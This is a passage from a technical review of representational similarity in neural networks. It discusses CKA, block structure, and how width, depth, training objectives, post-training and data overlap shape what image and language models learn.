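Kornblith and colleagues repeated the width experiment with CKA, comparing ten networks at each width on the CIFAR-10 test images. CKA between networks with different random initializations approached 1 as width increased, and early layers needed fewer filters than later layers to reach that level.

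There are at least two explanations for why wider networks learn more similar representations. One is the infinite-width argument, in which random differences between neurons average out. Another, which Morcos and colleagues had in mind, is the "lottery ticket" hypothesis that a large network succeeds because it contains a small subnetwork whose random starting weights happen to be good. If so, two wide networks are more likely than two narrow ones to contain the same subnetwork. Both explanations predict the trend, so these experiments can't distinguish between them.

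### A stricter test

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, found far less similarity between random starts. They trained five copies each of several VGG and ResNet classifiers, on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and tried to match neurons in the same layer of two copies. Two sets of neurons match if a weighted sum of the neurons in either set can reproduce every neuron in the other, with an error of at most a fraction ε of that neuron's length. (The length here is that of the vector of the neuron's activations over all inputs.)

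To find the largest match, their algorithm starts with all the neurons in both layers, removes any that the other layer's remaining neurons can't reproduce, and repeats until no more can be removed. The similarity score, which is the share of neurons that remain, was almost zero in most convolutional layers of the deep networks. Layers near the input and output sometimes scored higher, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the networks sharing the same images and labels. Even in those layers, they found very few small groups of neurons that matched.

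They were unsure whether the networks had learned different representations or whether matching subspaces was a poor way to compare them. An analysis by Kornblith and colleagues makes the second explanation more plausible. It found that two networks shared mainly their high-variance directions, which were only a small part of the representation. In a final layer with 64 neurons, the networks shared about ten directions, which is also the number of classes in CIFAR-10.

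CKA gives these few directions most of the weight, while the matching test requires one network to reproduce whole neurons of the other. Suppose 90 percent of a neuron's squared length lies in shared directions. The remaining 10 percent puts it √0.1 ≈ 0.32 of its length away from anything the other network can produce, so it fails for any ε below 0.32. Each neuron that fails also leaves fewer available to reproduce the others. The same pair of networks can therefore have a matching score near zero and a high CKA.

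### Block structure

The trend with width no longer holds when a network becomes large relative to its training data. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) varied width and depth separately in ResNets. The deep networks had the standard width and 32 to 164 layers, while the wide networks had 14 to 38 layers and up to ten times the standard width. They trained ten copies of each network on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and computed CKA between all pairs of layers.

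As the networks got wider or deeper, many consecutive layers developed nearly identical representations, usually in the last two of the network's three stages. Nguyen and colleagues call this pattern "block structure". It appeared in every copy of the large networks they checked, although its size and position varied, and also in networks without skip connections.

Kornblith and colleagues had already seen a similar pattern in plain convolutional networks. Going from 10 to 18 layers raised accuracy from 93.9 to 94.8 percent, but with 66 layers it was only 91.3 percent, and more than half of that network closely resembled its last layer. Accuracy held up in the deeper ResNets, with 93.5 percent on CIFAR-10 for the 32-layer network and 94.4 percent for the 164-layer one.

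To find out whether block structure depends on a network's absolute size or its size relative to the training set, Nguyen and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and trained on fewer images. Narrower and shallower networks then developed block structure too. Task difficulty also seems to matter. On CIFAR-100, which has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, block structure appeared only in deeper networks.

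Three findings connect block structure to a single direction in the representations:

- In the affected layers, the first principal component explained a large fraction of the variance. In networks without block structure it did not.
- This component was nearly the same throughout the run of layers.
- When the researchers removed the component and computed CKA again, the block structure almost disappeared.

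The layers in the block structure also contribute little to accuracy. Linear probes became steadily more accurate from layer to layer in small networks, but barely improved across the layers of the block structure. When Nguyen and colleagues deleted parts of the middle stage but kept the skip connections, test accuracy changed little. The layers still apply nonlinear functions to their input, so they aren't inactive.

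Small ResNets with different random starts had similar representations at corresponding layers. In large ResNets with different random starts, layers outside the block structure were still somewhat similar, but layers inside it were highly dissimilar. When Nguyen and colleagues compared wide and deep networks of similar accuracy, layers at roughly the same proportional depth also matched, except those in the block structure, which were unique to each network.

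### A few images behind the disagreement

In a 2022 follow-up, Nguyen and colleagues traced the dominant component to a few images whose values along it were orders of magnitude larger than the median. In one 164-layer ResNet, these images all had blue backgrounds, while in a second copy trained from a different random initialization, they had white backgrounds. In networks trained on tissue scans, the extreme images had other features, such as clear pink backgrounds or large dark spots.

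The researchers tested whether the background was responsible by filling a whole image with the colour of a dominant image's top left pixel. A plain blue image activated the first network even more strongly than the original photograph, while a plain white one had much less effect. The second network showed the opposite pattern.

Two large networks could therefore represent ordinary images in much the same way and still have a CKA near zero, because one responds strongly to blue backgrounds and the other to white ones. Suppose each network has one direction with variance 90 and ten with variance 1, and that the networks agree perfectly on the ten small directions but not at all on the large one. Their CKA is then 10/(90² + 10), or about 0.001.

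Block structure is also avoidable. Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective whenever the first component of a layer explained more than 20 percent of the variance. This removed the block structure without reducing accuracy. Shake-Shake regularization, which randomly mixes the outputs of parallel branches, also eliminated it. Random changes to the colours of the training images reduced it, as did smaller batches and starting from a network already trained on other data.

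Several of these methods, including the penalty, also made separately trained copies more similar. Large networks can therefore learn more similar representations than they do under standard training. Part of the increase may come from how CKA weights directions, though. Shrinking the dominant component gives the other directions more weight, and the networks may already have been similar in those. Comparing the original networks without their dominant images would show how much of the increase reflects a change in what the networks learned.

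### Different errors at equal accuracy

Wide and deep networks also make different mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained 100 copies of a 62-layer ResNet and 100 copies of a 14-layer ResNet with twice the width. The two groups had statistically indistinguishable accuracy on CIFAR-10, but they tended to fail on different images. The differences were much larger than those between two groups of 100 deep networks, so random initialization can't explain them.

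On ImageNet, the researchers increased either the width or the depth of one stage of a ResNet-50. Accuracy differed significantly between the wide and deep versions in 419 of the 1,000 classes, when chance alone would produce about 50 at the threshold they used. The wide networks did better on scenes such as seashores and libraries, and the deep ones on consumer goods, but there was no difference for dogs.

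These effects are small. On 68 classes of structures and geological formations, the wide networks were right 74.9 percent of the time and the deep ones 74.6 percent. Class differences accounted for only 11 percent of the variation in accuracy differences between individual images. The effects are still evidence that width and depth are not interchangeable, and that evidence doesn't depend on any similarity score.

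### Agreement between networks of different widths

In the block structure experiments, data was scarce relative to the size of the largest networks. Vyas and colleagues instead studied networks that see mostly new data throughout training. They trained ResNets on ImageNet and on CIFAR-5m, a version of CIFAR-10 with five million images, and they trained transformers on text. They scaled the weights and learning rates so that wide networks would approach the feature-learning limit.

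Early in training, sufficiently wide networks had nearly identical losses and gave nearly identical outputs for individual test examples. How wide they had to be depended on the task:

| Training data | Width needed for near-agreement | Length of training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m | 128 | one pass |
| ImageNet | about 512 | four passes, with altered copies of the images |
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia articles) | about 4,000 | one pass |

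Networks of different widths were also similar internally. On CIFAR-5m, CKA between ResNets of different widths rose towards 1 as the networks got wider. Training changed the distribution of inputs to neurons in the last block from a bell curve to another shape. This new shape was nearly the same at every width, so the similarity did not come only from the random starting weights. In transformers, attention patterns also became more alike as width increased.

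Vyas and colleagues did not find the same consistency under other common scaling schemes. Most of their evidence concerns losses and outputs, and they measured hidden layers in fewer networks and on fewer tasks.

On ImageNet and text, narrower networks gradually fell behind wider ones during training. Vyas and colleagues separate two causes. The first is variance, which arises because the function a network learns depends on its random initialization. Variance shrinks in proportion to 1/width, and averaging the outputs of many networks removes it. But averages of narrow networks still did worse than a single wide network. The researchers call this remaining gap, the second cause, the bias of narrower width. In narrow networks, it was much larger than the variance.

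They explain the bias with a simplified network whose features stay fixed. Its average loss after training time t is

L(t) = Σₖ cₖ² exp(−2λₖt),

where cₖ² is the share of the target that lies in pattern k and λₖ is the speed at which the network learns that pattern. The speeds hardly depended on width. The shares did, with narrow networks having more of the target in slow patterns.

In an example with one fast pattern (λ = 1) and one slow pattern (λ = 0.1), a wide network with 10 percent of the target in the slow pattern has a loss of about 0.06 at t = 3, while a narrow network with 30 percent has a loss of about 0.17. Averaging more narrow networks doesn't help, because on average each still has 30 percent of the target in the slow pattern. Vyas and colleagues found a similar but small effect in ResNets trained on CIFAR-5m.

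This bias complicates the earlier finding that wide networks are more alike. It means that narrow networks not only vary randomly but also, on average, learn something different from wide networks in the time available. Kornblith and colleagues saw a related pattern in representations, with networks generally more similar to others of the same width than to the widest network.

Repeating data weakens the agreement between networks of different widths. When Vyas and colleagues trained repeatedly on 200,000 images, differences in training loss remained even between the widest networks, but differences on test images nearly vanished. With 50,000 images and half the labels corrupted, test performance also varied strongly with width, and some averages of narrow networks outperformed averages of wider ones. Together with the block structure experiments, these results suggest that width makes networks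 more alike mainly when there is enough clean data to constrain the extra capacity.

### Relative depth in language models

Layers of different language models also correspond by relative depth. In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) compared 24 public models from five developers, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They ran 2,048 web texts through each model, took the last token's vector after every layer, and computed mKNN with k = 10 for all pairs of layers. The overlap expected by chance is about 0.005.

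For every pair of models, the overlap in neighbours was highest between layers at corresponding depths. Within a single model, layers far apart had different neighbours. Obvious similarities between some texts therefore can't fully explain the pattern, since those texts would be neighbours at every depth.

Wolfram and Schein give the example of an article about ice climbing. Seven of its ten nearest neighbours were the same in layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Many of these texts had nothing to do with climbing but ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. In layer 30 of the Llama model, all ten neighbours were different from those in layer 10, and six of them were also neighbours in layer 40 of the Gemma model. The researchers found no obvious feature that these later neighbours had in common.

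The correspondence is only roughly proportional. Layer 10 of the 32-layer Llama model, 31 percent of the way through, matches layer 20 of the 42-layer Gemma model, 48 percent of the way through. Llama's layer 30 matches Gemma's layer 40, and both are about 95 percent of the way through. Wolfram and Schein describe the shared sequence as stretched and squeezed to fit each model. Kornblith and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classifiers, where making a network deeper effectively inserted new layers between the old ones.

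The diagonal shows that the order of representations persists across large changes in model size. But these models differ in width, depth and training text, so it doesn't show whether width or depth affects how much two models overlap. Wolfram and Schein cite a more controlled comparison, which found a diagonal between BERT-base and BERT-large. Those two models share a design and training text, but BERT-large is both wider and deeper. Separating the effects of width and depth would require models trained on the same text with equal numbers of parameters, some wide and shallow and others narrow and deep.

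### Which early results need recalculating

The plot of CKA against width from Kornblith and colleagues is the main result that needs recalculating, because CKA can rise with width even for unrelated networks. They used the ordinary formula, without debiasing or a shuffled baseline. The general trend will probably hold, since with 10,000 test images, an effective dimension of 500 would give a chance level of only 0.05, far below the values near 1 that they reported.

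Their own data are also evidence against inflation as the whole explanation. The chance level rises with the width of either network, so inflation alone would make a narrow network score higher with the widest network than with another narrow one, but they generally found the reverse. Their finding that early layers become similar at smaller widths is less certain, because early layers have more positions, and therefore more neurons, and some of their similarity comes from the input pixels.

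The CKA curve from Vyas and colleagues should get the same check, but their results on losses, outputs and attention patterns don't need it. An attention pattern has one weight for each pair of tokens, so its size depends on the length of the text, not the width of the model.

Width can also inflate PWCCA, but Morcos and colleagues largely avoided the problem by comparing a random 128 filters from the final layer at every width. On the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, two unrelated sets of 128 filters would have an average correlation of about 0.04, while two unrelated sets of 3,584 filters, the number in the widest networks, would have one of about 0.2. Morcos and colleagues note that sampling a smaller share of the wide layers should, if anything, make wide networks look less similar. Their result therefore doesn't need recalculating for width, although it covers only one layer.

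Inflation can't explain the low scores that Wang and colleagues found either, because extra neurons make it easier to reproduce the other network's activations. The 2020 study of block structure used a debiased estimator, so its scores don't rise with width by chance. However, CKA gives too much weight to a few unusual images, and debiasing doesn't change that. The language model results need no correction for width because they use mKNN. Wolfram and Schein also examined all pairs of layers instead of reporting only the best match, so deeper models didn't benefit from having more pairs to search.

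## Training experiments that vary the objective

The width and depth experiments kept the objective fixed, usually as label prediction. A network trained on the same images without labels is optimized for a different task, so it may not represent the images in the same way. The most direct test is to train the same architecture on the same images and vary only the objective.

### What each objective rewards

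| Objective | What the network must do | What it can afford to ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Label prediction | Name the class of an image | Differences within a class |
| Contrastive matching | Match two altered copies of an image | Whatever the alterations change, such as colour |
| Masked reconstruction | Fill in hidden patches of an image | Very little, since local detail counts |
| Image–caption matching | Pick the right caption for an image | Details that captions leave out |
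| Next-token prediction | Continue a text | Anything that doesn't help to predict later words |

SimCLR, a widely used contrastive method, makes two altered copies of each image by cropping, changing colours and blurring. For a copy a and its partner a′, the loss is

−log [ exp(s(a, a′)/τ) / Σᵥ exp(s(a, v)/τ) ],

where s is the cosine similarity of two representations and v runs over all the other copies in the batch, including a′. The temperature τ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The loss is low when a lies close to a′ and far from copies of other images. CLIP applies the same idea to captions. As *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes it, an image and its caption are the matching pair, and the captions of other images are the ones to keep away from.

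### Labels against contrastive training

In *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (2021), Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues trained three ResNet-50s with SimCLR and three with labels, all on CIFAR-10. They computed CKA between the layers of the two groups.

Each block passed on the sum of its input and output. These sums were similar at corresponding depths under both objectives until the last of the network's four groups of blocks, where their similarity fell rapidly. The outputs alone were similar only in the very early layers. Grigg and colleagues conclude that the networks reach similar representations in dissimilar ways. The skip connections probably help keep the sums similar, since they carry similar inputs forward even when the blocks add different things to them.

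Two further measurements explain this drop. In one, Grigg and colleagues altered every test image in two ways and computed CKA between each layer's representations of the two sets. In the SimCLR networks this score rose with depth, most of all in the last few layers, so these networks had learned to ignore the alterations. In the supervised networks it fell until the last group of layers and then rose only slightly.

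The other measurement compared each layer with an ideal arrangement in which all images of a class share one point. CKA with this arrangement rose steadily with depth in both kinds of network, and sharply at the end of the supervised ones. Contrastive training therefore moves a network towards the goal of supervised training without using labels, but supervised training doesn't produce the invariance that SimCLR rewards. Linear probes also became more accurate with depth in both kinds of network, even where the representations were diverging.

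The invariance part of this result is less certain. The SimCLR networks trained for 1,300 epochs on strongly altered images, while the supervised networks trained for 300 epochs on mildly altered ones. The invariance test also used each network's own kind of alteration. A supervised network trained on SimCLR's alterations might have learned to ignore more of them.

### Why the two can agree

Self-supervised contrastive training pushes the representations of two different cat photographs apart because it does not use class labels. Luthra, Mishra and Galanti (2025), in *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, compare its loss with a "negatives-only" supervised loss, which is the same except that the sum in the denominator leaves out other images of the same class. With C equally common classes, same-class images make up only about 1/C of the batch (10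 percent for 10 classes, 0.1 percent for 1,000), so the two losses become closer as the number of classes grows.

Training could still amplify a small difference between losses. The proof therefore follows the gap between the two networks' tables of cosine similarities, in a simplified version of training that updates the similarities directly. Both networks have the same random start, batches and alterations. With learning rate η and batch size B, each step multiplies the existing gap by at most 1 + η/(2τ²B) and adds at most ηΔ/(τ√B), where

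Δ = 2e^(2/τ)(1/C + ε) / (1 − 1/C − ε)

and ε is a sampling error that shrinks as batches grow. Adding up the steps gives a ceiling on the final gap, and so a floor under CKA.

The formula predicts that agreement increases with the number of classes and the temperature, and experiments with ResNet-50s confirmed both predictions. But the formula guarantees almost nothing, because it includes e^(2/τ), which is about 485 million at τ = 0.1, one of the temperatures in the experiments. Luthra and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds can become vacuous after the first few epochs of large-scale training.

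After 1,000 epochs on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection with 200 classes, CKA with the contrastive network was 0.87 for the negatives-only network and 0.043 for a network trained with a full supervised contrastive loss, which also pulls all images of a class together. A network trained on ordinary label prediction fell in between. Yet linear probes were 44.6 percent accurate on the contrastive network and 48.7 percent on the fully supervised contrastive one. The representations therefore differ because of how tightly the loss clusters each class, not simply because it uses labels.

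*Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) derives the connection in the opposite direction, starting with a supervised loss and approximating it with unlabelled images and their altered copies. Neither derivation fully explains the ResNet results on CIFAR-10, because the dataset has only ten classes, the theory guarantees the least agreement when classes are few, and the supervised networks were trained with ordinary label prediction.

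### Shared errors

Networks with different objectives also tend to fail on the same images. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020), in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, measured this with error consistency,

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where two classifiers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right on 80 percent of images, independent errors would give 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent agreement. An actual agreement of 84 percent would make κ 0.5.

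One study compared eight contrastive ResNet-50s with 24 supervised networks of various designs on silhouettes, edge drawings, and pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Contrastive networks were as consistent with supervised networks as networks within each group were with one another. Both groups were much less consistent with people.

The errors shared by contrastive and supervised networks are weaker evidence of similar representations than they seem, because the contrastive networks needed a classifier to label images, and that classifier was trained on the same ImageNet labels. Some of the shared errors may come from those labels. SimCLR was also a partial exception, since it was much more robust to some kinds of noise and relied less on texture. Geirhos and colleagues could not tell whether its objective or its data augmentation was responsible.

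### Vision transformers under six kinds of training

Contrastive learning and classification both train a network to tell images apart, while reconstruction doesn't. *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) compared six vision transformers of the same size, two from each of three groups: explicit supervision (one trained on labels, and CLIP, trained on captions), contrastive self-supervision (DINO and MoCo) and masked reconstruction (MAE and BEiT).

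In the final layer, the class tokens were usually most similar within a group. MAE was an exception. Its class token was as similar to those of DINO and MoCo as to BEiT's, although its objective doesn't involve the class token. The patch tokens grouped differently, with DINO, MoCo and MAE all highly similar, while the label-trained network and CLIP had little in common. Those two produce their outputs from the class token, which may leave their patch tokens freer to differ.

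BEiT is less similar to the others because it reconstructs the image in its own last layers, while MAE uses a separate decoder that its developers discard after training. Removing a network's last layers can therefore change how similar it appears to other networks.

Attention patterns also diverged late. In all six networks, attention became more local around layers 3 to 6, and by then it could already pick out foreground objects. In the later layers, it became global again in networks trained with labels, captions or a contrastive objective, but stayed more local in those trained by reconstruction.

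Representations could be highly similar without being equally useful. Nearest-neighbour classification of ImageNet images was 76 percent accurate with DINO's class token and 45 percent accurate with MAE's. The networks were also trained on different data, ImageNet-21k for the label-trained network and captioned web images for CLIP, so Walmer and colleagues could not isolate the effect of the objective as cleanly as the ResNet experiments did.

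### Captions with the images held fixed

*Data or Language Supervision* (2025) trained CLIP and DINO from scratch with the same architecture, on the same 10 million images and for 20 epochs each, but gave captions only to CLIP. CLIP scored 9.3 percentage points higher on fine-grained recognition, and the two were about equally robust. Some pairs of images were close together in CLIP's representation but far apart in DINO's, typically because they shared an object category or contained similar written text.

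So captions change the representation even when the images stay the same. Language may not explain the whole change, because DINO also uses a different kind of loss, in which a network learns to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself.

*Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) trained identical vision transformers either to classify images or to give a frozen language model input for writing captions. The two kinds of encoder reached similar accuracy but used the images differently, and this difference persisted across datasets and model sizes.

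### Different tasks with the same loss

An experiment can also keep the same loss function but change which label the network learns to predict. Hermann and Lampinen (2020, *What shapes feature representations?*) generated pictures in which shape, texture and colour varied independently, and trained convolutional networks (AlexNet and ResNet-50) to classify one of the three. To compare two networks, they measured the distances between each network's representations of every pair of pictures, then correlated the two sets of distances. This method is called representational similarity analysis (RSA).

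| Pair of networks | Mean RSA |
|---|---|
| Both trained on shape | 0.624 |
| Both untrained | 0.619 |
| Both trained on texture | 0.408 |

A network trained on one task was more similar to an untrained network than to a network trained on a different task. Architecture and layer had little influence compared with the task.

Linear probes suggest why a network trained on shape and one trained on colour can end up less similar to each other than to their untrained states. The probes could already partly decode all three features from the upper layers of untrained networks. Training on shape made shape easier to decode and the other two features harder, though probes still decoded them above chance. The shape and colour networks therefore start out similar and change in different directions.

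Hermann and Lampinen also found that RSA scores can barely reflect a hard feature even when the network has learned it. They trained a small network to report both an easy feature, which a linear layer can extract, and a hard one, which needs a nonlinear combination of inputs. Its representation still scored as very similar to that of a network trained on the easy feature alone.

How similar trained and untrained networks appear may depend on the measure. In *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, Sharon and Dar (2024) describe the similarities reported in earlier work as moderate or even quite low, but they find much higher ones using CKA. When they trained a ResNet-18 with the Adam optimizer, the first layer's CKA with an untrained network reached nearly 1 once the ResNet had fitted all its training images.

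These results contradict each other less than they seem to. The high value comes from the first layer, whereas Hermann and Lampinen studied upper layers. The high value also disappeared with plain SGD, in vision transformers and in narrower ResNets. The 2020 claim is about a ranking, which a higher score for one kind of pair doesn't disprove. Sharon and Dar did not compare networks trained on different tasks, so they could not check whether those pairs would score higher on CKA too. Computing both measures on the same layers of the same networks would settle the question.

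### Masked, next-token and diffusion training

For language models, the objective determines which parts of a text the model can use to make a prediction. Next-token prediction trains the model to predict each token from the tokens before it, with the loss −log p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) at every position. Masked language modelling hides some tokens and trains the model to predict them from the text on both sides. Masked diffusion does the same but varies the share of hidden tokens from none to all. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) describes this as training on many prediction orders, including left to right.

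*A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (Touchent and de la Clergerie, 2026) reports the best-controlled comparison of representations. A 22-layer French model, already trained with masked prediction, continued training on 10 billion tokens of biomedical text with either next-token or masked prediction. Both versions then trained on another billion tokens with masked prediction.

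The average difference between the two objectives, measured as 1 − CKA, was 56.5 percent, compared with 49.7 percent between two masked-prediction runs that differed only in their random seed. Comparing these differences at each layer is more useful. The difference between objectives was 5 to 44 times the difference between seeds in layers 0 to 7, and about equal to it in the middle and deep layers.

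This is the opposite of the pattern in image networks. The ratio can be high simply because random seeds hardly affect the early layers, but the raw differences in those layers were also large only after next-token training. The change also affected performance. The next-token detour raised the average score on eight medical tasks from 58.9 to 61.6. Freezing the low layers during the detour reduced the score to 59.3, while freezing the middle layers reduced it only to 61.2.

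Touchent and de la Clergerie suggest that next-token prediction affects the low layers more because it gives feedback on every token, compared with 15 to 30 percent of tokens in masked prediction. But next-token training also stops tokens from attending to later ones. The experiment changed both at once, so it doesn't show whether the denser feedback or the restricted attention was responsible.

The difference hardly shrank over another 8 billion tokens of masked prediction. Two models with the same final objective can thus differ because of an earlier one. Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, found a similar imprint in larger models:

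- LLaDA learned by diffusion from the start. Its representations barely changed from layer to layer in the first 13 layers, with cosine similarities above 0.95.
- Qwen2.5 learned by next-token prediction and has no such plateau.
- Dream-7B started as Qwen2.5 and then had diffusion training. Its layers still followed Qwen2.5's pattern closely.

The plateau makes LLaDA's layers easier to skip. LLaDA kept 94 percent of its score on school mathematics problems with six layers skipped, while Qwen2.5 kept 42 percent with four skipped. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also found smooth changes across LLaDA's layers, using both CKA and cosine similarity.

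But LLaDA and Qwen2.5 were trained on different data, so the objective may not explain the whole contrast. These scores also compare layers within a single model, so they don't measure how similar the two models' representations are. A better test would compare the representations of models like those in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, which kept architecture and data fixed.

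### Post-training

After pretraining, developers usually change the objective. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

Reinforcement learning tends to change representations less than supervised fine-tuning does. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared models trained with each method to similar accuracy on a new task. Their similarity to the original model, measured with a version of CKA that considers only near neighbours, was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. In *PRISM* (2026), ordinary CKA between representations before and after reinforcement learning stayed above 0.998 at every layer, in two transformers and a hybrid of attention and Mamba. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026), some individual concepts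 became harder to separate after supervised fine-tuning but not after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

Representations can change even when CKA is near 1. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked the features of a sparse autoencoder during reinforcement learning. By the end, the overlap between the active features and the original ones had fallen from 1 to 0.716. The largest drift in any feature was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27.

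Supervised fine-tuning also acts mostly on late layers. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that CKA between a 32-billion-parameter model and its fine-tuned version stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then dropped to about 0.94. The measured similarity also depends on the inputs used for the comparison. Wolfram and Schein found that Gemma-2-9B and its instruction-tuned version had similar neighbours at every depth on web text, but that their neighbours in the later layers were much less similar on prompts containing instructions.

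All of these studies compare a model with the earlier version from which it inherited its weights. They show that post-training changes a model's representation little, but they can't show whether it makes two developers' models more alike.

### Separating the objective from the task

An objective consists of a task, which is what the network has to predict, and a loss, which scores its predictions. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained networks on the same ImageNet labels and varied only the loss. Measured with CKA, the networks' representations differed only in the last few layers. Losses that separated the classes more strongly gave higher accuracy on ImageNet but features that were less useful for other tasks.

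The image networks trained on shape, texture or colour used the same kind of loss for different tasks, yet their upper layers were more similar to those of untrained networks than to each other. Task and loss are therefore better treated as separate factors. Changing the loss alone can still greatly alter the final representation: the CKA between contrastive and fully supervised contrastive networks was 0.043. A survey that compares public "supervised" and "self-supervised" models varies both task and loss, and usually the image alterations as well.

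In image networks, the objective appears to affect mainly the last layers, but CKA may understate its effect on early layers. Shared input pixels raise the CKA scores of early layers, so high scores there are weak evidence that the objective did not change them. The next-token detour supports this concern, because its comparison with a second random seed revealed a large effect in the early layers. Repeating the ResNet-50 comparison with a second-seed control at every layer would show whether the objective also affects early layers in image networks.

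## Training experiments that vary the data

Two language models can have "the same data" in several senses. They may be trained on exactly the same documents, or on different documents from one source, such as two halves of a web crawl. In the second case they share a distribution (how often each kind of text occurs) but no examples. Data also vary in amount and in diversity, meaning how many kinds of text or task they include. Outside the laboratory these properties tend to rise together, since a larger crawl is usually more diverse and has more in common with other crawls. But in the co-occurrence account the distribution is decisive, while the multitask argument depends on diversity, and neither requires shared examples.

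### Shared examples, classes and labels

*Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* directly tests the effect of overlap in training data, using three kinds of experiment. In the first, the researchers trained pairs of models with the same architecture on equally large training sets and varied the share of examples that appeared in both. They used ResNet-18 image classifiers, variational autoencoders (which compress an image to a short code and reconstruct it) and nanoGPT, a small language model trained on Shakespeare.

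The second experiment varied the share of image classes, or of text collections for nanoGPT, that the two training sets had in common. This also changed how many examples the models shared and how diverse each training set was. The third experiment avoided that problem by using ColorShapeDigit800K, a set of pictures that vary in colour, shape and digit. Both networks trained on the same pictures, and only the labels they learned to predict differed.

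The table gives approximate CKA values at no overlap and at full overlap, taken from the ends of straight lines that the researchers fitted to their scores. "Unfamiliar" data are photographs of house numbers for the image networks, Wikipedia text for the Shakespeare models, and collections that neither model had seen for the other nanoGPT pairs.

| What the pair shares | Models | CKA, familiar data | CKA, unfamiliar data |
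|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.45 → 0.57 | 0.57 → 0.67 |
| Examples | ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.49 → 0.61 | 0.70 → 0.77 |
| Examples | nanoGPT, Shakespeare | 0.80 → 0.87 | 0.78 → 0.85 |
| Classes | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.76 → 0.65 | 0.39 → 0.63 |
| Classes | ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.61 → 0.62 | 0.58 → 0.70 |
| Text collections | nanoGPT | 0.79 → 1.00 | 0.58 → 1.00 |
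| Labels (same images) | ResNet-18, ColorShapeDigit | 0.01 → 0.65 | 0.21 → 0.61 |

Training on the same examples makes networks only a little more similar. Two ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 with no images in common had a similarity score of 0.45, which rose to 0.57 when they were trained on identical images. That is still far from a perfect match, so the other differences between the training runs mattered more than the choice of images. The autoencoders scored about 0.99 regardless of overlap, and the researchers suspect that these networks were too small to learn rich representations.

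The score at zero overlap may partly reflect the inputs used to compare the models. *Dogs aren't Cars* argues that when the inputs span many categories, CKA mostly measures whether both models can tell the categories apart. Two competent CIFAR-100 classifiers will both separate lorries from dolphins, whichever photographs they were trained on. In the same paper, the lowest-capacity models aligned most closely under CKA, which would also fit the autoencoders' scores. Comparing the ResNets on images of a single category would show whether shared examples matter more for finer distinctions.

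Sharing classes gave less consistent results. Similarity rose on unfamiliar images but fell from 0.76 to 0.65 on CIFAR-100. The researchers attribute the fall to features being more spread out in networks that had learned more classes, which they saw in two-dimensional plots. That can't be the whole explanation, because CKA ignores overall scale. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of sharing classes, because the number of classes each network learned changed along with the overlap.

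The effect of labels is much larger and easier to interpret. With identical pictures but no labels in common, CKA was close to zero, and with the same labels it was about 0.65. This agrees with what Hermann and Lampinen found for networks trained on shape, texture or colour. Sharing images evidently doesn't make two classifiers similar if they have to extract different information from them. (The test had only three levels of overlap and one architecture.)

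The researchers also ranked the three kinds of overlap by mutual information, which measures how much one learns about a pair's CKA from knowing its overlap. Examples scored 0.360, labels alone 0.566, and examples combined with classes or text collections 0.747. They conclude that the combination has the strongest effect. But mutual information has no sign, so the fall on CIFAR-100 counts towards the 0.747 just as a rise would. The figure for labels also comes from a different set of images. The ranking therefore reflects how well each kind of overlap predicts similarity, not how much similarity it produces.

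All these networks are small, and each pair shares an architecture. The researchers later extended the work to large language models and diffusion models. The evidence remained clear for image and text classification, but the trends in language generation were weaker.

### Several tasks about one world

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, found that models can become similar without a common task, in contrast to the near-zero score for different labels. The "world" in this experiment is the coordinates of 5,075 real cities. Seven geometric tasks generate the training text, such as giving the distance between two cities or stating whether two line segments between cities cross. A small transformer is trained only on code names and answers, such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769", and never on the coordinates.

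Models trained on a single task arranged the cities differently depending on the task. Training on distance produced thread-like structures, training on angle produced a curved sheet, and training on compass directions produced separate clusters. CKA varied a lot even between copies trained on the same task. But a linear probe could recover the cities' coordinates from most of these models, so they held much the same information in different geometries.

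Park then trained models on two or three tasks each and compared only models with no task in common. The average CKA between these models was much higher than between single-task models, at about 0.85 in layers 4 to 6. Training on three tasks instead of two raised CKA further in layer 3 but not in layers 4 to 6. Copies of the same multi-task model also differed less from one another.

This is good evidence for Huh and colleagues' multitask argument, at least in a small, artificial case. The single-task models were accurate too, so high performance alone doesn't explain the agreement. Park also argues that the agreement isn't a side effect of how hard the models were to train, because their representations had essentially stopped changing after the first 15 percent of training.

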